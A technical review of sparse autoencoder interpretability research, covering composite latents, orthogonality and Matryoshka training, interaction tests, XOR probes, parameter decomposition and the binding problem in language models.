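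The composition rate is weaker evidence that OrtSAE found the parts. Korznikov and colleagues gave the meta-SAE a quarter as many meta-latents as the SAE has latents, so it could copy a quarter of the decoder directions exactly and explain about 25% of the variance even if no two latents had anything in common. After subtracting that floor, the composition rate fell from 0.24 to 0.09, a larger proportional drop than in the raw figures. But the same floor applies to a dictionary of random directions, which would look highly atomic by this measure. The average cosine similarity between an OrtSAE latent and its nearest neighbor is 0.112, close to the roughly 0.09 expected for random directions in a space of this size. The penalty pushes directions apart, and the composition rate is lower when directions are far apart, so the two are not independent.

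Other comparisons depend less on the penalty. About 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every latent of the BatchTopK SAE, while only 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents lacked a counterpart in OrtSAE. This difference is consistent with Till's argument that combinations displace rare features, but a meaningless direction would also count as new. Automatic descriptions predicted the latents' firing about equally well for all three types of SAE.

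The researchers also rewrote BatchTopK latents as sums of OrtSAE latents, keeping only close matches with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A latent that fires only on "Queen" became one latent for "Queen" and another for titles and royalty. A latent for "jaw" became latents for "jaw", mouths in general, and the token "aw". These examples resemble the absorption of a general feature by a specific one, since queens are royal and jaws belong to mouths. Each sum also includes a latent for the specific word, so the general latents did not capture everything about it.

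### Dictionaries that must work alone

A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of smaller dictionaries nested inside one another. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of five reconstruction errors, one for each size:

loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents alone. Each latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it.

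Suppose the data combine ten colours with ten shapes, and the smallest dictionary has 20 latents. With one latent for each colour and one for each shape, it can reconstruct all 100 combinations, whereas latents for whole combinations would match only 20 of them. The small dictionary should therefore learn the colours and shapes separately. In an ordinary SAE, adding 100 more latents would allow a "red triangle" latent to replace "red" and "triangle". In the Matryoshka SAE, those two have to stay on, because without them the small dictionary would have no active latents to reconstruct a red triangle. The "red triangle" latent then adds nothing to the reconstruction.

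The argument depends on the parts entering the dictionary before the combinations. More than half the latents, 34,816 of 65,536, belong only to the largest dictionary and are trained on a single reconstruction error, as in an ordinary SAE. If two rare features both get their latents in this last group, nothing in the loss stops the SAE from combining them. Martin-Linares and Ling note that latents within one Matryoshka level can still be redundant or composed. The method would also have no effect on the toy data of Anders and colleagues, where four combinations need no more latents than four parts.

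Narrow SAEs tend to mix correlated features, so the smallest dictionary, with 2,048 latents, should be prone to this. Korznikov and colleagues raise this as an objection to the Matryoshka design. The general latents might therefore partly encode the features that usually occur with them, although the error terms for the larger dictionaries discourage this.

Bussmann and colleagues measured composition in two ways, and both showed less of it in the Matryoshka SAE. Its latents had lower cosine similarity to their nearest neighbours, and a meta-SAE explained less of its decoder variance (42%, against 55% for the ordinary SAE, again with a floor of about 25%). As dictionary size increased, the share explained by the meta-SAE rose for ordinary SAEs and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka SAEs. This fits the theory that spare latents encode combinations of features unless the loss prevents it.

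The researchers report that the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance with 40 active latents, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap at layer 20, where the Matryoshka SAE left about 20% more variance unexplained. But the model's prediction loss after substitution was about the same for both SAEs, so the additional error apparently falls mostly on parts of the activation that matter little for predicting the next word.

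Bussmann and colleagues also tested weaker nesting, either by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight or by using three nested sizes instead of five. Both changes slightly improved the model's predictions but made absorption worse. This is good evidence that the nesting itself reduces absorption. The paper does not report composition scores for these variants.

### Penalising latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild

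Levinson's method in *MetaSAEs* trains a meta-SAE at the same time as the main SAE and uses it as a critic. The main SAE incurs a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty pᵢ falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The training loss includes the average of pᵢ over all latents, multiplied by a weight λ₂. For unit-length directions and σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0.61 if half the squared length is missing, and 0.37 if the reconstruction is zero. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE held fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE.

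This penalty can be high for composites that OrtSAE barely penalizes. If a latent is an equal sum of eight perpendicular directions, its cosine with each is only 0.35, which gives an OrtSAE penalty of about 0.12. A meta-SAE that has learned those eight directions can rebuild the latent completely, so the latent gets the maximum penalty of 1. But the parts are also easy to rebuild. If many latents share "red", the meta-SAE will learn "red", and the plain "red" latent will then get one of the highest penalties in the dictionary, even though it is the one a researcher would want to keep.

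Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 1,800 meta-latents and nine combinations of λ₂ and σ². The best setting, λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, had three main effects compared with the same SAE trained alone:

- The average size of the correlation between two latents' firing, written φ, fell by 7.5%.
- The average "fuzzing" score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248.
- The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

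Replacing the original activations with the penalized SAE's reconstruction made the model's predictions 3.1% worse, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty did not help. At λ₂ = 1, the reconstruction error rose by 13–20% and the average φ also rose, which suggests that this penalty works only in a narrow range of strengths.

Lower φ doesn't necessarily mean fewer composites. Suppose red and triangle each occur on 10% of inputs and occur together on 5%. Separate latents for them have a φ of 0.44. A combined code has three latents, for red only, triangle only and red triangle, which never fire together, so each pair has a φ of −0.05. The combined code therefore scores better than the correct one. φ favours separate latents when the parts are independent, but composites are most useful to an SAE when the parts are correlated. Levinson found that the penalty mainly reduced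 positive correlations, but a dictionary that merged more correlated features would show the same change.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The ordinary SAE in the main comparison had an average φ of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215. The jointly trained SAE's average is only about 2% lower than theirs. The two baselines may come from different evaluation runs, in which case the 7.5% reduction could still be right.

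The fuzzing score measures how well a language model can use a description of a latent to distinguish real examples of its firing from altered ones. Composite latents such as "red triangle" are easy to describe, so they should score well. The improvement from joint training was also uneven, with only 51.6% of matched latents scoring higher.

The results on Gemma 2 9B were inconclusive, with small changes in φ in both directions. Only one of the six settings, the one that did best on GPT-2 Large, had a clearly higher fuzzing score (8.6%), but that figure comes from only about 1,000 latents. Levinson calls these results directional because the SAEs were not fully trained and the scan for co-occurring latents was small.

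### "Too" and "let"

Levinson's clearest examples of separation are words with several uses. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fires on "too" both when it means "excessively" and when it means "also". After joint training, one latent fires on "too" meaning "excessively" and another on "too" at the end of a sentence like "me too". A latent for "let" splits into three, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission.

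These cases differ from separating "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle", because a red triangle has both properties at once, while each use of "too" has only one meaning. The original latent fired on both uses, and each new latent fires on some of those occurrences. This is feature splitting, or the repair of a polysemantic latent if the two meanings have nothing in common in the model.

The new latents might themselves be composites. Levinson describes one of them as "too" for excess in contexts of regret, limitation or a bad outcome, much like the "the" latents that Till took to be combinations. Most of the new latents also had lower fuzzing scores than the originals. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its replacements 0.681 and 0.174. The original "let" latent scored 0.641, and its replacements 0.646, 0.273 and 0.497.

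### Features that really are close together

Pushing latent directions apart can also create latents that match no feature in the network. Suppose a network stores feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0.5, 0.87), with a cosine of 0.5, because they lead to similar predictions. A penalty that makes the two latents perpendicular might leave the first at (1, 0) and turn the second to (0, 1). An input with only feature B then activates the first latent at 0.5 and the second at 0.87. The reconstruction is exact, but the first latent wrongly indicates that feature A is present at half strength.

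Breaking up a real feature by mistake adds one active latent and no reconstruction error, provided the budget allows the extra latent. One would therefore expect a small rise in reconstruction error whether the penalty has separated a composite or broken up a real feature. OrtSAE's "Queen" example could be either. Till anticipated this problem, warning that too strong a penalty could hinder the discovery of somewhat aligned features. Levinson similarly explains the failure at λ₂ = 1 by suggesting that the penalty may have forced apart directions that shared real structure.

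*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a more selective approach called MP-SAE. Its encoder picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, then picks the next to explain what remains. The resulting features are only conditionally perpendicular. The design aims to reduce overlap between levels of a hierarchy, such as animals and dogs, while tolerating it within a level, such as between dogs and cats. This would help separate colour from shape only if colours and shapes acted like different levels.

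*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) takes another approach, penalising overlap between the encoder weights of one top-level latent and the decoder direction of another. Two decoder directions can then be similar without a penalty as long as the encoders separate them. The combined code from earlier sections would still incur a penalty, because its "red only" latent needs a negative encoder weight on "triangle". The paper's stated aim is to encourage compositional features, but the clearest benefit it reports is fewer latents that never fire.

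### Tests with known combinations

The results for OrtSAE, Matryoshka SAEs and joint meta-SAE training do not include a count of how many known combinations the SAE learned as single latents. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with a hierarchy of parent and child features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the parents, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption, but the data had no independent attributes, such as colour and shape, that could merge.

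Bussmann and colleagues also tested networks trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance. With up to about 150 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs matched those features and reconstructed the board about as well as other SAEs, and they did slightly worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues consider the chess model a poor guide to language models because it has only 512 dimensions. Still, researchers know more of the correct features here than in any other comparison on a trained network, and Matryoshka SAEs show no advantage.

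Two language-model tests come closer to measuring whether a dictionary keeps features separate. Spurious correlation removal uses a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the nurses are women. The researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier can then use profession instead. A "female nurse" latent would make this harder, because switching it off removes information about both gender and profession. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.308, OrtSAE 0.322 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.385. The ranking was the same on Llama-3-8B. OrtSAE and the Matryoshka SAE had nearly equal composition rates in both models, so something else, perhaps the Matryoshka SAE's lower absorption, must explain why it did better.

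The RAVEL benchmark tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. If composite latents tie attributes together, as the Tokyo latent seemed to in GPT-2, an SAE with fewer of them should score higher on the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues found equivalent scores for the BatchTopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE and OrtSAE.

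## How to tell a combination the model uses from one the dictionary made up

A loss that pushes latents apart may split an artefact of the dictionary into its parts, or it may break up a combination the network uses as a unit. Researchers can't tell which from the loss alone, so they have to look at what the network does with the parts and with the combination.

### A test for interactions

The post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses "atom" for a direction in activation space that has a specific function in the model. "Red triangle" is then an atom only if the pair does something that red and triangle don't do separately. So the model uses a combination as a unit if some component computes it non-additively, or if some later component's response to it differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

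Two tiny networks show the difference. Let a be 1 if red is present and 0 if not, and define b the same way for triangle. One network has a single unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The other has two units, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), and outputs their average.

| | One unit, ReLU(a + b − 1) | Two units, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a red triangle | 1 | 1 |
| Output on red alone or triangle alone | 0 | 0.5 |
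| Output on neither | 0 | 0 |
| Drop on a red triangle after removing red | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop on a red triangle after removing both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Drop on a red triangle after switching off a "red triangle" latent | 1 | 1 |

Both networks receive the same vectors (a, b), so an SAE trained on them would be the same for both. If it has a "red triangle" latent, switching that latent off lowers the output by 1 in either network. This common check shows that the latent's contribution matters, but not whether the network treats it as a unit.

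Removing one part at a time does distinguish the networks. In the single-unit network, removing red costs 1, removing triangle costs 1, and removing both also costs only 1. In the two-unit network, the separate costs of 0.5 add up to the joint cost of 1. If f(a, b) is the output, the interaction is

I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is 1 for the single unit and 0 for the pair of units.

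Whether two features seem to interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose red and triangle each add 2 to the log-odds of some next word, which start at −4. The features don't interact, but the word's probability is 0.018 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one and 0.5 with both, so the interaction measured on probabilities is 0.28. Measuring log-odds, or the input to a particular component, avoids this problem. Language models also rescale their activations at every layer, so few interactions will be exactly zero, and researchers have to decide how large one must be to count.

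Gradients can hide an interaction. At a = b = 1, the single unit's output rises at the same rate with a as with b. Multiplying each slope by the feature's strength gives red and triangle a contribution of 1 each, but these numbers don't show that either contribution would vanish without the other.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that interventions on activations can also mislead, because changing activations along a direction can have the intended effect on the output even if the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 on red triangles and −1 on everything else, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, although a later component would respond if it changed. A researcher tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) by copying the value along it from a red triangle, (1, 0), into another input,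 (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The later component responds, so the diagonal appears to carry "red triangle", even though the model never uses it on real inputs. Decoder directions that mix several features are vulnerable to this error, so it is safer to edit activations and also compare inputs that contain red alone, triangle alone and both.

### Adding 6 and 9

The last digit of a sum is a combination that a model can't get by adding up separate evidence from the two numbers. To detect sums that end in 5, a model should score the pairs (6, 9) and (5, 0) high and the pairs (6, 0) and (5, 9) low. No weighted sum can do this, for the same reason that none could pick out Olah's black circles and white triangles. Any model that adds reliably must therefore compute an interaction between the digits.

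Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found latents that look like this interaction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers from their inputs instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. On the problem 36 + 59, some latents estimated the sum as roughly 92 while others computed the last digit. One of the last-digit latents fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates latents for sums that end in 5. The researchers call such latents lookup-table features because they act like entries in a memorised addition table. They plotted when these latents fire on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

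The same latent fires outside arithmetic problems. In a list of astronomical measurements, it fires when a period of about 39 minutes begins at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. It also fires in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model can predict the publication year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the latent for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

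This is strong evidence that the model reuses one computation in very different texts. The swap was an intervention on Claude itself and not only on the transcoder. However, the swap shows only that later components use the last digit of the sum. To test whether they also keep track of which pair produced it, researchers would have to swap in the latent for 7 and 8. The sum would still end in 5, so any change in the model's behaviour would mean that the pair matters.

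The interaction also doesn't have to take the form of a table with one unit per pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles around while moving forward. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating their positions on it. For the last digit, one turn of a circle corresponds to 10, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or 5. The cosine of the combined angle is

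cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

so this method multiplies parts of the two representations. It is non-additive, but it has no unit for 6 and 9.

A sparse dictionary could still represent such a rotation as a lookup table. Its output is a weighted sum of latents that are each on or off, so the simplest way to reproduce a smooth function of two digits is to have each latent cover a small region of inputs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The two papers studied different models, and Claude may really have units for digit pairs. The additivity criterion shows that the model combines the digits, but not how many units it uses to do so.

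Lindsey and colleagues also selected their examples, and they estimate that their graphs of connections between latents gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition circuit therefore shows that such conjunctions exist, but not how common they are.

### Why would a model represent "red or triangle, but not both"?

The exclusive or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them is present. Rohin Shah argued that if a language model linearly represents two properties, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when it has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (January 2024) that Shah was right.

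The result was surprising because adding features together can't produce an XOR that a linear probe can detect. As with the digits, if the model only adds a red vector and a triangle vector, a probe's scores for "red alone" and "triangle alone" have the same total as its scores for "red triangle" and "neither", so no threshold can separate the first pair from the second. "Red and triangle" is easy to detect, because a probe that adds one point for each feature gives only the red triangle a score of 2. A probe for "red triangle" can therefore succeed whether or not the model combines the two features, while a successful probe for their XOR shows that some component computed an interaction.

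Marks also pointed out that models can't have a deliberate representation of every XOR. The number of possible XORs of two or more features roughly doubles with each added feature, and 20 features give more than a million. The proposed explanations are either that the model computes some of these combinations because they are useful, or that the XORs are side effects of other computations.

One reply to Marks was that a probe can recover XOR even if the model doesn't compute it, as long as the model stores some interaction between the two features along a new direction. For example, if a is 1 for red, b is 1 for triangle, and c is 1 when both are present, then a + b − 2c equals the XOR. We therefore can't tell from a probe's success whether the model has a unit for "red triangle", for "exactly one of the two", or for some other function of both.

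Another comment on the same post attributed the XORs to interference. Models use the same neurons for many computations, and a neuron that helps compute both A and B may be closer to its limit when both are present. The output for A then depends slightly on whether B is present. The same can happen when attention moves information about A between tokens and carries some information about B with it.

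Even a small side effect can make the probe succeed. Suppose that when red and triangle occur together, shared neurons add 0.1 along the third direction, a tenth the size of a real feature. Then a + b − 20c is 1 if exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. If there is little noise along c, a probe will detect the XOR perfectly, although the model may have no component that responds to it.

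So the XOR result establishes only that some component computes an interaction. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could take the activation on a red triangle and replace it with the sum

x(red alone) + x(triangle alone) − x(neither)

which keeps both parts and removes only the interaction. If the model's later layers behave the same, the interaction was a by-product. A dictionary might still give it a latent if it is large and common enough, and that latent would describe something real in the activations without being a unit the model relies on.

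### Features that don't come apart into single directions

Some representations span several directions but aren't combinations of separate features. The standard example is the days of the week, which some language models place in a circle. Researchers looking for such structures defined a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift can split its coordinates into two lower-dimensional parts that are either independent or don't occur together. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

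They found candidates by training an SAE, grouping latents with similar decoder directions, and reconstructing the model's activations from one group at a time. They then measured independence by looking for the rotation at which one part gives the least information about the other. They measured non-co-occurrence in two dimensions by looking for the line with the largest share of points near it.

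The circle of weekdays fails both tests, so it is a single two-dimensional feature by this definition. Knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates aren't independent at any rotation. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven days.

"Red" and "triangle" would usually count as reducible. If colour and shape vary independently, they pass the independence test. If they are correlated but often occur alone, they can pass the second test, because inputs with only red lie on one line and inputs with only triangle lie on another. Two colours, such as red and blue, pass the second test more easily because an object is rarely both. If red and triangle always occur together in a fixed ratio, their activations form a single line, so there is no two-dimensional feature to reduce.

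The definition of irreducibility would be misleading if red and triangle always occurred together and their strengths followed a curve. The pair would then count as irreducible, like the weekdays, even if later layers read red and triangle separately, because the tests measure only the distribution of activations. The additivity criterion concerns how the network uses those activations.

The researchers added a causal test for this reason. They asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, moved the activation along the circle, and found that the answer changed predictably. This shows that the model reads the day or month from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle. *A geometric calculator*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to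 get 14, and converting the result to February. It represents these numbers as positions on several circles. Moving the activation from August to September on the month circle would change the answer even if the model adds this way, because it would then start from 9 instead of 8.

### Structure that comes from the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from Apollo Research, argues that methods like SAEs are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations describe their statistical structure, for example by giving the shortest description of them in bits. Features of the model are the ones its computations use, and they would give the simplest diagram of how the model's parts affect one another.

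In one example from the post, a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats them as unrelated, perhaps because nothing in training rewarded it for learning the connection. A dictionary trained on its activations would still find the curve and could assign latents to its segments. If the model computes x + y, the two numbers don't interact in its computation, so every latent for a particular combination of x and y describes a pattern in the data rather than a combination the model uses.

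The post applies the same reasoning to blue and red squares and circles. An SAE will learn the sparser code, with one latent per combination, even if later layers read colour and shape separately, as they did in the toy network of Anders and colleagues. A method designed to look for two colours and two shapes would find them, but only because the researcher already knew the answer.

A commenter objected that SAEs sometimes find separate parts. The post's authors agreed and gave a case where separate latents are sparser. If every input has three active colours and three active shapes, 6 separate latents are active at a time, compared with 9 latents for the combinations. They added that the model doesn't have to use the sparser description, whether that is the separate latents or the combinations. They claim that activations from a single layer can't settle which one the model uses.

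Another commenter questioned whether the distinction matters. On this view, a model doesn't use human concepts, and a dictionary translates its activations into them. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding their effects gives the effect of "red". This translation might be less convenient than one with a plain "red" latent, but it doesn't misrepresent the model.

This is correct for effects on the inputs the researchers have studied, but a combined code is worse when they want a simple description that also covers new cases. With ten colours and ten shapes, a component that responds only to red connects to one latent in a factored code and to ten in a combined code. The combined code also has no latent for red with an eleventh shape, although the model's component would respond to it.

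The reply in the comments was that the same defence applies to individual neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error, unlike an SAE, and adding up the right ones would recover any feature, but working out which ones to add is the whole task of decomposition. The commenter answered that neurons are hard for people to understand, and that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even without knowing how it groups them. They disagree partly about the goal, since composite latents are acceptable in a readable list of what a model represents but not in an account of how it computes.

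The post also describes a problem that affects more than combinations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the direction in their activations that gives the answer. The activations also vary in other directions, as a by-product of the approximation. A dictionary cannot distinguish the important direction from the others, and latents for the by-products may fire on sensible-looking inputs. A commenter recovered the important direction by analysing gradients of the output, which in this example are all multiples of the output weights. This supports the post's argument, because the gradients contain information about the next layer that the activations lack.

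Its proposed remedies are to guess the structure of the computation in advance, to use activations or gradients from several layers, or to work with the weights. Transcoders take the second approach but are not a complete solution. If a layer only rotates the curve of x and y, a transcoder trained to predict the layer's output can still divide the curve into segments. The post acknowledges that standard transcoders have problems similar to those of SAEs. For the digit pairs in Claude, the arithmetic guarantees that the digits interact. A transcoder latent for "red triangle" would need a separate test for an interaction.

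### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's units in its weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into a sum of components, only a few of which are necessary on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motivation that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

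Attribution-based parameter decomposition was the first method of this kind that removes parts to see which ones matter. It trained components that were each as large as the whole network, took a lot of compute, and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with smaller pieces of individual weight matrices and trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. This method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better than the earlier one did. Later work identified induction heads, which are attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it, in a small transformer trained on a toy task.

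Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

where each V is the direction that a subcomponent reads and each U is the direction that it writes. For every token, a subcomponent gets an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies it by a number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay almost the same. An important subcomponent must stay on, while an unimportant one can be fully on, fully off or anything in between. During training, the method picks some of these numbers at random and others specifically to disrupt the output.

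This requirement works against invented combinations. Take the two-unit network from the start of this section, in which red feeds one unit and triangle feeds the other. Its correct subcomponents are "red to unit 1" and "triangle to unit 2". A decomposition could try to save one on red triangles by adding a subcomponent that reads red and triangle together and sends 1 to each unit:

| Input | Correct input to the two units | Marked as important | Result if the unimportant subcomponents are also on |
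|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | The combined one | (2, 2) |
| Red alone | (1, 0) | Red | (1.5, 0.5) |

The combined subcomponent works only if the others are off, so the method penalises it. An SAE has no similar penalty because its encoder decides which latents are on, and training doesn't test what would happen if the inactive ones were on.

In the single-unit network, the weights read a + b through a single subcomponent. On red alone, the unit receives 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs 0, and reducing the weight leaves the output at 0. The same is true on triangle alone, so the subcomponent matters only on a red triangle. Parameter decomposition would correctly find a unit for the conjunction.

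The language model in the 2026 paper has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues gave its 24 weight matrices 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 necessary per token. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number used, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested. If wide dictionaries fill their spare latents with combinations, a method that avoids combinations should use about the same number of units however many are available, as this one did. This doesn't prove that the subcomponents are the model's units, since a method could also settle on the same number of wrong ones.

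The clearest conjunction in the model involves phrases like "it is". In an attention layer, each token has a query, which determines what it looks for in earlier tokens, and a key, which determines what it offers to later ones. The strength of attention from one token to an earlier one depends on the product of the first token's query and the earlier token's key. One query subcomponent responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Because the two are multiplied, their contribution to attention is large only if both are present.

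The query subcomponent responds strongly to "is" in "she is" too, but it matters for the output mainly after "it", "there" or "here". So the model computes the combination non-additively, and the combination affects its predictions. The detector is crude and often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers left its effects on later layers for future work. Attention that combines properties across tokens may also help a model keep track of which property belongs to which object.

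The decomposition only approximates the model. Using just the subcomponents marked as important, in proportion to their importance, raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The requirement that unimportant subcomponents can be on or off in any combination also holds only loosely. When the researchers searched for the most disruptive combination, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an extensive search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many inactive subcomponents. As with additivity, someone still has to decide how small an effect must be to ignore.

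Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this, but say they are not confident it is the best choice.

For composite latents, the largest gap in parameter decomposition is in showing whether subcomponents interact. A decomposition can show that one subcomponent reads red and another reads triangle, but whether the two interact depends on the neurons they feed. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated interaction by measuring how often two subcomponents send strong signals to the same neurons on the same token. Most pairs scored low, although a few subcomponents overlapped with many others. The researchers call the measure crude, and it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output. Nobody appears to have used parameter decomposition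 to check disputed SAE latents, such as the ones for Einstein or for "the" in mathematical prose.

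## Binding attributes to entities

Suppose a network describes a scene with a red triangle and a blue square by adding up four feature directions, each at strength 1:

red + triangle + blue + square

A blue triangle next to a red square gives the same four terms. Both scenes therefore produce the same vector, so no later layer could recover which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call the task of representing such pairings the binding problem.

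Combined units such as "red triangle" and "blue square" could distinguish a scene containing those two objects from one containing a blue triangle and a red square, but this would require one unit per pair. It also works only if each pair has its own direction. If the network represents each pair as the sum of its colour and shape directions, both scenes add up to red + blue + triangle + square. An SAE that receives the same vector for both scenes activates the same latents. So when one vector represents both objects, a composite latent whose direction is only the sum of its parts can't record which colour goes with which shape.

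In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg raised the binding problem for brains, where a red triangle beside a blue square would activate the same color and shape neurons as a blue triangle beside a red square. He proposed that neurons mark features as belonging together by firing at the same moment. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing relations that have a direction. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the difficulty with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which look identical when their feature vectors are summed. Their survey groups several decades of proposed solutions by whether they bind features with matrices, products of vectors, or references between tokens.

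### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which bind vectors by multiplying them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains them in terms of fillers and roles. In a fraction, for example, the number 3 can fill the role of numerator. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. One then adds the grids for all the pairs.

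For the coloured shapes, let colours be the fillers and shapes the roles. Red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), triangle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1). The grid has a row for each colour entry and a column for each shape entry.

| | Red triangle, blue square | Blue triangle, red square |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the summed grid | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second row of the summed grid | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Grid multiplied by triangle | (1, 0), which is red | (0, 1), which is blue |
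| Grid multiplied by square | (0, 1), which is blue | (1, 0), which is red |

The two scenes now differ, and multiplying the grid by a shape's vector returns that shape's colour.

With these vectors, each number in the grid stands for one pair, so the grid is the combined code. With other vectors, the numbers mix several pairs, but every pair still has its own direction. The cosine between two products is the product of the cosines of their parts. If triangle and circle are at right angles, the products for "red triangle" and "red circle" are too, because 1 × 0 = 0, but the sums red + triangle and red + circle have a cosine of 0.5. A dictionary trained on product-bound activations should therefore contain pair latents whose directions barely overlap. A meta-SAE would break these latents down very little, and OrtSAE's penalty on similar directions would not affect them.

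The drawback is that the product of two vectors of 768 numbers is a grid of 589,824. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later literature as a collection of tricks for compressing the grid back to the original length while keeping it approximately readable. They doubt that products map naturally onto today's networks. They cite a largely negative search for this kind of binding in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but also some recurrent networks that show tensor-like structure. They also describe a scheme for binary vectors that shuffles one vector and takes its XOR with the other. They think such schemes deserve investigation because Marks found XORs in language models.

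### Separate tokens and copied features

Transformers have an advantage over a single summed vector because they keep one vector for each token. In "a red triangle and a blue square", attention can copy "red" to the token "triangle" and "blue" to the token "square". Each of those vectors is then a sum of one colour and one shape, and its position identifies the object they describe. A "red triangle" latent on the token "triangle" therefore doesn't need to encode the binding.

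The copy usually arrives in a changed form. An attention layer passes what it copies through a matrix, so the token's vector becomes roughly

r = x + Ay

where x holds the token's own features, y holds the features of the other token, and A is the matrix. Reversing x and y gives a different result, so the network can represent an ordered pair by adding. It also gives every feature a second direction. If "red" is the direction v, a copied "red" is Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. In an idealised case with m features and a random matrix, they expect a dictionary to find 2m latents, two for each feature. They leave open whether real networks behave this way.

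These duplicates differ from composite latents but could mislead researchers in a similar way. Two latents might both get the label "red" when one represents that the current word is red and the other that a neighbouring word is. Merging them would lose the information about which word is red.

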